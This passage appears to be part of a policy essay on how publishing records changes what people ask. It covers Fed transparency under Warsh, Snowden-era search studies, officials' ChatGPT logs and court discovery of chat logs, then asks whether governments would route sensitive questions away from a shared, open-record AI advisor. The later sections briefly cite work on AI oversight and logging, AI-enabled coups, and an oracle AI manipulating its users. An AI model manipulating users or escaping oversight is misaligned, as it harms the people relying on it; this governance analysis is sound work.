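The statement after Warsh's first meeting, in June, was about a third of the usual length, according to The MortgagePoint's *Fed Officials Were Split on Interest Rate Direction at Last Meeting* (2026). The July statement was roughly 115 words long, by the count in FXStreet's *115 words, six meetings* (2026). Cortright's *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces* (2026) reports that Warsh did not submit his own interest-rate forecast in June and declined to promise a press conference after every meeting. In 2014 he had advised the Bank of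 England to publish more on the day of a decision, suggesting a statement of perhaps half a dozen paragraphs.

Critics of these changes argue that markets need the information. In *Is it a problem if the Fed speaks too much?* (Mena, 2026), Derek Tang, an economist at the forecasting firm Monetary Policy Analytics, says Fed officials used speeches and projections in 2022 to show they were serious about inflation. This raised borrowing costs in advance, so in his view the Fed did not have to raise its own rate as far.

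That argument doesn't apply to transcripts, which come out far too late to guide anyone's borrowing. A short statement reduces what the Fed tells markets on the day of a decision, but not what members say in the meeting or what staff write down, though FXStreet's headline describes the Fed as "shrinking the record".

| What the Fed produces | When outsiders get it | What has changed under Warsh |
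|---|---|---|
| Statement | Same day | Much shorter |
| Press conference | Same day | No promise to hold one after every meeting |
| Minutes | About three weeks later | The June minutes were 14 pages, slightly shorter than usual |
| Transcript | After five years or more | Not mentioned in the published remit of the communications task force |

The June minutes also show why the transcript matters. Warsh called that meeting a "family fight", but the Committee voted unanimously. According to the minutes, "many participants" expected rates to end the year within or slightly below the current range, and "many other participants" expected them to be higher. Readers won't learn who said what until the transcript is published, probably in early 2032.

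An unrecorded conversation can become public years before a recorded one, with no official text to correct the account. Over dinner after the first day of the Fed's June meeting, Warsh told the other 18 members about his plan for five task forces of outside experts. Governor Christopher Waller replied that he could say what they would conclude if Warsh told him who was on them. Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a 'Good Family Fight' at the Fed* reported the exchange the following month, citing people familiar with the dinner.

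### What might change in the record

One of the Fed's five task forces will review how the Fed "conveys policy deliberations and decisions", according to The MortgagePoint's *Fed Announces Leadership, Members of Five Task Forces* (2026). Its leaders are Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England when it still erased its tapes. The remit is broad enough to cover transcripts but does not mention them, and the task force can only report to the FOMC, which makes the decisions.

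The minutes released in August also show that Warsh had asked the Committee whether it should hold six scheduled meetings a year instead of eight, so that two full months of data could accumulate between them. According to Central Banking's *Warsh called for fewer FOMC meetings in July*, he argued that this would give staff "more time to consider strategic monetary policy issues". The Committee made no decision, and the 2026 calendar is unchanged, The Straits Times reported in *US Fed policymakers' inflation concerns increased at July meeting, minutes show* (2026).

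Warsh had made almost the same case to the Bank of England, saying that four weeks was rarely long enough for the outlook to change. Fewer meetings would produce fewer transcripts, but the effect on the record would depend on where members held the strategic discussions. Under the present rule, staff would transcribe any held in FOMC meetings. In these accounts of the minutes, Warsh's proposal concerns the calendar, not the transcripts.

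Meade has speculated that Warsh might ask the FOMC to copy the Bank of England and stop recording the first day of its meetings, or stop publishing that part of the transcript. She told Hays that this would need at least a show of hands from members and, in her view, consultation with Congress. She was not sure the change was necessary. When she left in 2021, members tended to speak at length without interruption, but they had real differences and went on discussing them over coffee.

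She also pointed to a difference between the two committees. MPC members are individually accountable to Parliament, which is a strong reason to publish what each of them says when voting. By contrast, Greenspan told Congress that the FOMC was accountable as a body. Warsh himself warned in 2014 against assuming that the Fed's experience would carry over to the Bank, and we should be equally wary of assuming that the Bank's experience would carry over to the Fed.

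The research on FOMC transcripts gives a further reason for caution. Hansen and colleagues found that after 1993 newcomers brought more to the economic discussion, while back-and-forth declined mainly in the policy discussion. If the Fed recorded only the policy discussion, it would lose the apparent benefit of publication and keep the apparent harm. This objection would be weaker if members now treat the policy discussion as a round of prepared statements, as MPC members did on their second day.

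### The case for earlier release

Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, argued in October 2026 that the Fed should make itself more accountable by publishing sooner both its transcripts and the Tealbook, the staff's briefing book for each meeting (Koroes 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

The timing supports his argument. A Fed chair's term lasts four years, so under the present rule nobody outside the Fed can read the transcripts of a chair's first year before the Senate decides on a second term. Warsh's term ends in 2030, and the transcripts of his first meetings are due about two years later. Governors, whose terms can last 14 years, are easier to judge by what they said in office.

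Publishing the Tealbook earlier would expose the staff's forecasts but nothing a member said. Staff might still soften their advice if they expected outsiders to compare it with the Committee's decision, which is why Warsh gave the Bank's briefing papers the same delay as its transcripts. Publishing transcripts earlier would put more direct pressure on members, and the transcripts would come out while some members were still arguing about the same rise or fall in rates.

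If Congress shortened the transcripts' delay to a year or two, the Committee might also record less of its meetings, leaving outsiders with less to read. The threat of early publication helped to end the Memoranda of Discussion in 1976. Publishing the Tealbook sooner but keeping the five-year delay for transcripts would avoid most of that risk, because members' own words would stay private for as long as they do now.

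## Do people ask different questions when their queries are recorded?

Users of an open-record AI advisor, which would publish every exchange, would mostly ask questions, whereas FOMC members mostly state opinions in their meetings. A question can reveal what people don't know, what worries them or what they plan to do, even if the answer is dull. FOMC members asked 29% fewer questions in their policy discussions once they expected publication. But people in a meeting often ask questions to make a point to colleagues, while someone alone with an AI usually wants the answer, so the FOMC result may not apply to AI advisors.

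Researchers could study solitary questions of this kind after 6 June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google and other technology companies. According to the agency's slides, collection from Google began in January 2009. The leak therefore changed what people knew about the record of their searches without changing the record itself, much as Greenspan's announcement did for most FOMC members in October 1993.

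### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, measured how often people in the United States and its ten largest trading partners searched for 282 terms in each week of 2013. Some terms came from a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. A group of young professionals suggested another 101 that would be embarrassing but of no interest to the government. The rest were Google's 50 most popular searches of the year, included for comparison.

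Nearly 6,000 online workers then each rated one term from 1 to 5 on questions such as how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or with a friend. The researchers fitted this model:

search volume = β × (sensitivity rating × after 6 June) + term effect + country effect + week effect

The last three parts allow for some search terms being more popular than others, for differences between countries, and for weeks when people search more, so β is the extra change in searches after the leak for each additional point of sensitivity. The researchers also ran the test on 2012 data, as if the leak had happened in June of that year. The table shows β in points on Google's index, which averaged about 13. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

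| Sensitivity rating | Date tested | All 11 countries | United States | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with the US government | June 2013 | −1.22 | −2.23 | −1.12 |
| Trouble with a friend | June 2013 | −1.46 | (−0.11) | −1.59 |
| Trouble with the US government | June 2012 (false) | (−0.16) | (+0.07) | (−0.18) |
| Trouble with a friend | June 2012 (false) | (+0.24) | (+0.20) | (+0.24) |

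Americans searched less for terms that might interest the government, but no less for terms that would only get them into trouble with a friend, so they seem to have responded to who they thought was watching. People in the other ten countries searched less for both kinds of terms, which fear of the US government does not easily explain.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Marthews and Tucker (2015) reported that searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Tucker had earlier put the fall in the United States at around 5%, in a summary published by Wittes, *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014). *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It said such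 searches had decreased slightly while searches in general kept increasing.

Google publishes only an index scaled from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many fewer searches people made. The Homeland Security list also contains harmless words such as "agriculture" and "symptoms", and its terms averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for risk of trouble with the government. A list of more alarming terms might have shown a larger fall.

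### Wikipedia articles on terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied reading instead of searching. He took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched Homeland Security's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leak, then measured the gap between them and the change in slope.

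| Articles | Immediate drop in monthly views | Share of May 2013 views | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 853,586 | 29% | Still rising |
| Without the article on Hamas | 540,318 | 18% | Falling |
| The 31 most sensitive | 262,075 | 27% | Falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | (1,099) | Under 1% | (Rising) |

Penney dropped the Hamas article because wars in Gaza had raised its readership from about 72,000 views in a normal month to 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. The choice is reasonable, but the evidence that the effect lasted depends on it, because with the article included, readers came back at about the same rate as before.

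The comparison group is also a poor match. Before the leak, monthly views of the 31 sensitive articles had been growing by about 34,800 each month, which over 16 months adds up to more than half of their views in May 2013. The comparison articles, on security agencies, had shown no clear growth. The sensitive articles' rapid growth probably could not have lasted even without the leak. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leak, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

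The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that combined counts of phone and desktop views go back only to 2015. People were moving to phones during these years, which could explain a gradual fall in desktop views of any article, but not a sudden drop in June 2013.

Penney repeated his argument as an expert witness when Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA (Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*). Salzberg (2019), in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, replied that combining all the articles had produced spurious results, that the model left out other influences on readership, and that Penney could not fix this by deleting valid data. In an earlier reply, the *Salzberg Declaration*, he had followed the same articles until November 2018 and reported that views after 2014 stayed at about their 2012–2014 level, even after correcting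 for phones. If the decline in Penney's second row, about 33,000 views a month, had continued until November 2018, the articles would have lost nearly all their readers.

Salzberg's longer data are good evidence against a lasting decline, but they don't rule out a brief one. The Google study also supports a brief decline, and its false-date test is a safeguard that Penney's study lacks. Together, the two studies suggest that some people avoided sensitive subjects for at least a few months after learning that the government might be watching. In his later survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney accepts that significant gaps remain in the evidence.

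### Where the missing questions went

Neither study can show whether people stopped asking their questions or asked them elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker considered whether people had switched to search engines that promise more privacy, but noted that DuckDuckGo, one of the best known, had grown yet still handled only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013.

That small figure doesn't rule out people having moved their sensitive searches to DuckDuckGo. If sensitive searches made up 1% of all Google searches, a 10% fall in them would be 0.1% of Google's traffic, which a service of DuckDuckGo's size could have absorbed. A large share of sensitive questions can disappear from the record even if few people change their habits.

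Surveys offer some direct evidence of side channels. Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, a Pew Research Center report, found that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes, and 25% of that group said they had changed how they used technology. Schneier (2015), in *Survey of Americans' Privacy Habits Post-Snowden*, quotes more of Pew's figures. Among people who had heard of the programmes, 13% said they avoided certain terms online and 14% said they now spoke more in person instead of online or by phone.

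These are unverified self-reports, and they may miss changes that people did not notice in themselves. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) draws on social psychology to argue that surveillance pushes people towards what they think their group accepts, even when they are unaware of the effect.

### A minister's ChatGPT history

Journalists can sometimes obtain and publish the questions officials ask AI at work. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said in an interview that he often had conversations with ChatGPT. Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter for *New Scientist*, requested the full history under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle's department refused on 11 February because the history included personal exchanges (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). Stokel-Walker then asked only for what Kyle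 had written in an official capacity, and the department released it.

City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. None of this was secret, but a minister who wanted to look well informed might prefer not to ask for definitions in public, just as newcomers to the FOMC asked fewer questions than veterans after 1993.

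Kyle's old questions show what he asked when he did not expect them to be published. A second request covering the months after the release could show whether he, or other ministers, became more careful. The New World raised the possibility in its headline, *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, but that was a prediction.

British ministers can also easily keep a question private by using a search engine instead of a chatbot. They can look up "antimatter" on Google in confidence, but may have to disclose the same question if they ask ChatGPT. The New World reports that officials have kept ministers' search histories private on the ground that a search does not create new information, while a chatbot writes a new answer. New Scientist gives a similar account.

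Disclosure also depends on whether anyone keeps the questions. When asked for such data, the Scottish Government replied that it logged attempts to open AI websites but not what staff asked there or what answers they received, so it had nothing to release. Another of its replies, *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*, states that ministers' special advisers had confirmed they did not use AI for government business. That may be true, but the government has no record of queries to check it against. A third reply states that the government issued no new guidance on ChatGPT after the Kyle disclosure, and refers staff to its existing guidance on the risks and benefits of generative AI.

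### City officials' chat logs

Reporters obtained far more from cities in Washington State, where public records law covers work documents. Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Everett and Bellingham replied fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs in instalments. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the conversations as mundane, such as requests to fix computer code, format spreadsheets or summarise meeting notes. RANGE Media reports that officials also used the chatbot for policy and communications work.

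Cascade PBS's *Bellingham city employee's AI use sparks investigation* reports that a chat log showed a city employee asking ChatGPT to help "exclude" a vendor from a city contract, and that Bellingham was launching an independent investigation as a result. The law already let the public request city records when the employee typed the prompt. The employee either did not think of a chat as a record or did not expect anyone to ask for it.

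The incident shows that candid logs are useful to the public, but it also gives other employees a reason to be more guarded. Similar investigations followed elsewhere in the United States, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*, so more officials should now know that reporters may read their chats. Logs written since the first stories appeared in August 2025 could show whether behaviour changed.

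Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, found that local governments were still working out good practice for using AI. The state had issued guidance on AI for its own employees, but Jai Jaisimha, a Seattle technology entrepreneur, told Sanford that local governments' adoption of policies was more varied. Where the rules are unclear, an employee who stops using ChatGPT for a sensitive task may be trying to avoid breaking policy rather than to avoid press scrutiny.

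### Chat logs in court

Private users can also lose control of their conversations. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* asked the court in January 2025 to order the company to preserve users' chat logs. OpenAI replied that this would be disproportionate and would conflict with its data retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output that it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) treats the order as a sign of how courts will handle such data. The requirement ended on 26 September 2025, TechRound reports, so for about four months deleting a chat did not necessarily erase it from OpenAI's records.

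In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the other side 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations. Stein also rejected its argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more, from before it began filtering out copied books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

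Giving lawyers anonymised logs exposes users far less than publishing the logs under their names. But these rulings show that courts can override a company's promise to delete data. FOMC members similarly found that the confidentiality of their discussions depended on Congress. OpenAI could use the preservation order for a study like Marthews and Tucker's, comparing how often people asked ChatGPT sensitive questions before and after May 2025 in countries where the order was widely reported and in countries where it was not.

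Bradley Heppner, the defendant in a New York criminal case, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena. When the FBI searched his home, it found about 31 documents recording these conversations, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that the documents did not qualify for attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communication with a lawyer, or for protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. He noted that neither he nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

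Work done with AI may still be legally protected after the ruling. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary principles unrelated to the technology. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that a court might treat a chat differently if a lawyer had directed it, or if the user had a business version with a promise of confidentiality. It also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a ruling that protected work prepared with AI, so the law is not settled.

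Heppner had a strong reason to be careful and still put his exchanges in a form that investigators could seize. He is a single case, like the Bellingham employee, and he acted before the ruling made the risk better known. Lawyers will presumably now warn clients not to discuss their cases with a public chatbot. Clients who listen may ask a lawyer instead, using a side channel that the law deliberately protects.

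### Fear of surveillance and fear of publication

The 2013 studies measured how private individuals reacted to the fear that an intelligence agency might see what they searched for or read. Each was one of millions, and hardly any would ever learn whether an official had looked. If a minister's questions may be published, somebody is much more likely to read them, and will know who asked. The likely harm is also different, since a minister would face embarrassment or an inquiry rather than suspicion of terrorism. Publication might therefore have a larger effect than the 5% to 10% falls measured on Google, but not necessarily on the same questions.

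The American results on Google were similar. Searches that might worry the government fell, but searches that might embarrass people in front of friends did not. If people adjust to the reader they have in mind, officials who expect publication would probably keep asking for help with spreadsheets but avoid questions that reveal ignorance or an unpopular plan. However, that prediction comes from a different situation. The Kyle release, the city logs and the court cases show that other people can obtain AI conversations, but they include no comparison of what people asked before and after learning this.

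The Washington cities could provide such a comparison. A reporter or researcher could request the same departments' logs for the year before and the year after August 2025, then compare the share of questions about contracts, staff, legal risks and basic facts. The share would be more useful than the total because staff use AI more each year. Cities that received no request could serve as controls, although their staff may have read the news too.

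If people asked fewer sensitive questions, they might have dropped them or typed them into a private account. Counting the staff who use unapproved tools would not show which, because people also use them when they work better or when their employer offers no AI tool. Records like those the Scottish Government keeps could help. If sensitive questions disappeared from official accounts while visits to other AI websites rose, staff had probably moved their questions. If the visits did not rise, staff may have stopped asking, or used their own phones, which an office network does not log. An anonymous survey asking why people had changed tools could help show whether they had stopped asking or switched to their phones.

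## Would an AI advisor with a public record drive the important questions elsewhere?

Officials who use ChatGPT at work often create a public record without thinking about it. Users of an open-record AI advisor would know from the start that other people would read every question, so they could choose which questions to take elsewhere. Their choice would depend on how much a question reveals and how good their other sources of advice are.

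### Proposals for shared or logged advisors

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this kind of advisor. Some researchers want rival governments to share control of an AI, but they say little about who would read the questions. Others want overseers to read what officials ask an AI, but would mostly keep those records from the public.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about AI systems that can only answer questions, gives an argument for sharing one. Political and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, but they would all want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore agree on an oracle more easily than on an AI that acts for both. The paper is mainly about stopping a dangerous machine from manipulating its users, but it warns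 that a superintelligent AI could infer a great deal from any question. A rival government with a capable AI might also learn a lot from a published question.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries pool their best researchers in one lab that stays ahead of all others, so that neither has to fear the other has better AI. The lab would build one base model and tune it separately for each country, and the countries would split the computing power roughly equally for running it. Each government would presumably put its questions to its own version, where the other could not read them.

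Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sketched a project for a US-led coalition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites. The draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, such as when to release a model. The draft doesn't specify who may read a member's questions.

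Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group with sole use of an AI that is superhuman at strategy or persuasion could seize power. It recommends making such abilities public or, failing that, giving several trusted parties, such as legislators, auditors and journalists, the same access as the head of state. If neither happens, it recommends giving those parties logs and transcripts of how anyone uses the AI. A legislator could then read a president's questions, but the public could not.

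A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, recommends that the US government log all its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour by the AI to an oversight body, such as a special court or a congressional committee. At present, government contracts often require the AI company to keep no data.

The same article urges campaigners to request usage logs under the Freedom of Information Act, so some logs meant for overseers could reach the public. David Merrill used that law to obtain the FOMC's memoranda, and the Committee stopped writing them. Officials who expected such requests to succeed would have the same reasons to be cautious as users of an advisor with a public record. They would worry less about disclosure of military and intelligence uses, which are often secret.

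OpenAI announced a narrower plan in August 2026, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). Over the following year, it would work with oversight bodies to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine officials' questions to an AI and its answers. The participating institutions would control the records, and only authorised officials could see them. OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products, which could also win it customers.

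The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has come closest to proposing a public record. Its plan calls for the United States and China to agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, as saying that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

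Under the group's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would do all research that could produce a new model in special data centres. A public database would record everything that went in or out, including requests from members of the public. For example, if someone asked an AI to search a centre's internal files and report on a field of research, everyone else could read both the request and the report.

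The plan would give AI researchers something like an open-record advisor, but most other people could keep their questions private. Operators would have to log the use of AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and pass those logs to safety researchers. People using a chatbot for ordinary purposes could have their questions deleted, as long as the model was not among the most advanced. A minister's questions about how to handle a rival government could apparently be kept private too. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post in favour of the plan, notes that customers' data would stay protected.

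### Has anyone tested one?

Nobody appears to have tested an AI advisor when the other side can read the questions people ask it. The nearest experiment is *Choose Your Agent* (2026), in which people played three bargaining games. In each game they could act alone or use AI help, and the kind of help changed from game to game in random order. The three kinds were an advisor, which recommended an offer or a reply and explained why; a coach; and a delegate, which made decisions that the player could not veto.

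The researchers hid from each player whether the others were using AI, so the experiment can't show how people behave when rivals can see their requests for help. The advisor also volunteered its recommendations, so players didn't have to reveal anything by asking a question.

There is some evidence about how AI companies answer questions when the answers may be published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Planned Obsolescence, whose author helped run the process, reports that the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. Each company could redact what it had shared. METR had to show in advance how every question related to risk, so it couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models.

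For months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. When other researchers saw the material, they raised many points that the group had not considered. This account comes from one participant, who wants more openness, but it fits the other evidence that people prepare their words carefully when they expect outsiders to read them.

One proposed remedy is to let outsiders see the research itself, so that there are no answers for lawyers to reword. But that might not work for an AI advisor. Lawyers couldn't change a question after an official had typed it, so a cautious ministry would make officials clear their questions with lawyers first.

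### What a government can do with a sensitive question

Suppose two governments are negotiating a fishing treaty and share an AI advisor with a public record. One of them wants to know how large a cut in its catch its coastal towns could survive. If its negotiators ask on the record, they get the advisor's best answer, but the other government also reads that answer and learns that they are considering a cut.

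They could disguise the question by asking about many possible cuts in both countries, or by splitting it into harmless-looking questions about fish prices, jobs and port revenues, spread over several weeks. Questions to an AI cost little, so they could also add dozens of decoys. But a disguised question gets a less exact answer, and the other government can use its own AI to look for patterns in the record.

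The negotiators could also ask a different AI, perhaps one running on the ministry's own computers, though its answer may be worse and somebody may leak it. Or they could talk to their own fisheries economists first and bring the advisor only a prepared question, such as how much fishing the stock can sustain. This resembles the pre-meetings that economists have modelled, except that the private conversation takes place inside one government. The record would then contain mostly questions whose answers the negotiators expected to help their case.

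Finally, they could ask no one and negotiate without knowing what their towns could bear. The record would then look the same as if they had asked privately.

### An illustration with numbers

These numbers are invented to show how the choice works. Suppose a full answer to the fishing question is worth 10 to the government that asks, and the government loses 6 if the other side reads the question. Asking on the record is then worth 4. Asking a private AI whose answer is 60% as good is worth 6, or 5.4 after subtracting an expected loss of 0.6 for a 10% chance that the question leaks. The table compares this with the other options.

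| Option | Value of the answer | Expected cost of exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on the record | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ask a private AI, 60% as good | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Ask a private AI, 40% as good | 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Ask a disguised question on the record | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Don't ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the government must choose between asking openly on the record and asking privately, it will use a private AI that is 60% as good as the on-record one, but not one that is 40% as good. The two choices are equally attractive at 46%, because the private AI's answer is then worth 4.6, or 4 after allowing for leaks, the same as asking on the record.

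In this example, disguising a question makes it less useful to both sides. The answer is worth 8 and the harm from exposure is 3. A disguised question is worth more to the government than an open one, so the private AI now has to be at least 56% as good to attract the government. More questions therefore stay on the record, but readers learn less from them about what the government wants to know.

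More generally, leaving out disguise, a question leaves the record when

exposure cost × (1 − risk of a leak) > value of the answer × (1 − quality of the private AI)

The left side is the exposure the government avoids by asking privately, and the right side is the quality it gives up. If the private AI is 60% as good, the government will ask it a question worth 10 when the harm from exposure would exceed about 4.4. If the private AI is 90% as good, the threshold falls to about 1.1, so the government will ask even mildly awkward questions privately. If the private AI is just as good, the government will ask it any question it would rather hide, unless a leak is certain.

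The governments might agree to ban private AI for matters covered by the treaty. In the example, if the chance of being found out is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 14 to bring the question back, which is more than the answer is worth. If the chance is 30%, a penalty of less than 1 is enough, because the risk of exposure already removes most of the gain from asking privately. A ban would therefore depend much more on inspection than on punishment, and it would be hard to inspect every computer that can run a model.

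### How good would the alternatives be?

Both sides in a negotiation have reason to accept a shared advisor's answers, an advantage that no private AI can match. This helps when negotiators need to agree on a fact, such as the size of a fish stock. But a government working out the smallest catch it would accept doesn't need its rival to believe the answer, so the shared advisor loses its main advantage. The same is true of many of the questions that governments would most like to hide.

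The remaining difference between the shared AI and the private ones is capability, and the proposals for joint control would affect it differently. Goldstein and Salib would give each country its own version of the best model. Governments would then have little reason to take sensitive questions to a shared advisor with a public record, since each would have an equally good AI that the other couldn't read.

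Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ calculations, which would keep their own systems less capable than the project's. If members could use the project's best model only on the record, they would have a stronger reason to bring important questions to it instead of using their own systems. The treaty doesn't include this condition, and governments might refuse to join if it did.

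The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make the unrecorded alternatives worse for AI research in particular. Large experiments need many chips, and the United States and China would monitor the data centres that had them. But researchers could still discuss an idea in person, or think it through with a private chatbot, before testing it on the record.

Human experts would also remain available under any of these plans. Members of American agencies responded to the Sunshine Act by talking in pairs and voting in writing, which the Act allowed. If a treaty banned private AI, ministries would probably rely more on their own specialists, as they did before AI existed, though specialists would be a poor substitute on questions that only a very capable AI could answer.

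### How well do the earlier cases fit?

Any prediction about the advisor relies on cases that differ from it in important ways. The best measurements come from the FOMC, but its members were protecting their reputations, while a government consulting the advisor would mostly be protecting its plans.

Delaying publication should protect governments better than it protected FOMC members. A member's reputation can still suffer when the transcripts come out after five years, but a negotiating plan may lose its value once the governments sign the treaty. An AI advisor with a public record might publish immediately, however, while the plan was still useful to a rival.

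In the example, suppose publishing the question after the negotiations reduced the harm from exposure from 6 to 1. Asking on the record would then be worth 9, and a private AI that was 90% as good would be worth only 8.4, so nearly every question of this kind would stay. But neither government could check during the negotiations what the other had asked or whether the advisor had given them the same advice, and being able to check was the main reason for sharing an advisor.

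A delegation could also protect individual officials by publishing its questions under the country's name. An official could then ask for a definition without looking ignorant in public, although colleagues might still know who had asked. This would remove much of the pressure that FOMC members felt, but it would not hide the government's plans.

FOMC and Security Council members who settle matters in private still have to return to a recorded meeting to vote. Asking an AI advisor a question doesn't decide anything, so a government could stop using the advisor for sensitive matters and still take part fully in the negotiations. The FOMC's experience may therefore lead us to underestimate how many questions governments would take elsewhere.

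The Security Council is a better match in terms of who is involved, since its members are rival governments. They have also done important work off the record for decades. But the end of the Cold War and the wish to keep outsiders away could explain much of this. The Council's history therefore makes it plausible that governments would use a public advisor for show and do their real work elsewhere, but we can't tell from it how much of this would be due to publication.

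To consult privately, Council members also have to find a time, agree on a subject and rely on 14 other delegations to keep quiet. An official can consult a private AI without anyone's consent, so the advisor's public record would be easier to avoid than the Council's.

The largest difference is that an advisor's record would consist of questions, which can reveal a plan even when the answers are harmless. If a government asks how long its neighbour's fuel reserves would last, the answer may be in a published report, but the neighbour will want to know why the government asked.

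The studies of Google searches and Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leak are the closest evidence on this point. A government would have a much stronger reason to be careful than those users had, because it would know its rival was reading every question.

### The case for keeping a record anyway

A public record could be worth having even if governments took some questions elsewhere. Without a shared advisor, they would ask their own AIs and publish nothing, so any useful question on the record would be a gain. The advisor might do harm if it replaced private advice that governments needed, but that would happen only if they agreed to give up their other AIs.

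A record should also discourage people from using the shared advisor to do wrong. Forethought argues that attempts to seize power usually need secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. Suppose an official wants help rigging an election. The help is worth 10 to him, but he would lose 100 if anyone found out, so he won't ask on the record. With a private AI that is 60% as good and has a 10% risk of a leak, he would expect to lose 4, so he won't ask it either. If the risk of a leak is 5%, he would expect to gain 1 and will ask privately. The record keeps him from using the shared advisor in both cases, but whether he uses the private one depends on the risk of a leak.

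When somebody like this switches to a private AI to avoid the record, the record has partly worked, because he now has a worse advisor. This argument depends on the shared advisor being better than the private ones, since he would lose nothing by switching to one that was equally good.

The AI Futures Project argues that a company that wanted to cheat might outwit a few overstretched government auditors, but would find it much harder to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in a public log. The project also expects publication to make cheating less tempting, because rivals would immediately see any discovery the company made.

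Publication could also discourage useful research. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, people would bid for the right to take information out of the data centres, and everyone else could then read it for free. A company would have little reason to pay for an answer its competitors would get for nothing. Scientists who want credit for their work would mind less, so the plan might suit academic research better than commercial research.

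The project accepts that transparency has another drawback, which is leaks to secret projects. It estimates, very roughly, that about 67% of improvements in AI methods would leak to them under full research transparency, compared with about 14% if researchers worked inside a sealed site. It still prefers transparency because it thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. These are judgements by people who say they are not security experts.

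People might also ask better questions if they knew that others would read them. FOMC members brought more figures to their meetings after 1993, and officials might similarly check what information their own ministry already had before asking the advisor. Such preparation would help most with difficult questions. An official who only wants a term explained would gain nothing from an hour of preparation, and may decide not to ask.

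The strongest objection is that the record would mislead people about what was missing. Governments would take their most revealing questions elsewhere, so a government that saw no questions from its rival about evading a treaty might wrongly conclude that the rival had no such plans. It would be safer to treat the record as evidence only of what each side had asked the advisor, and to rely on inspections to find out what each side was doing.

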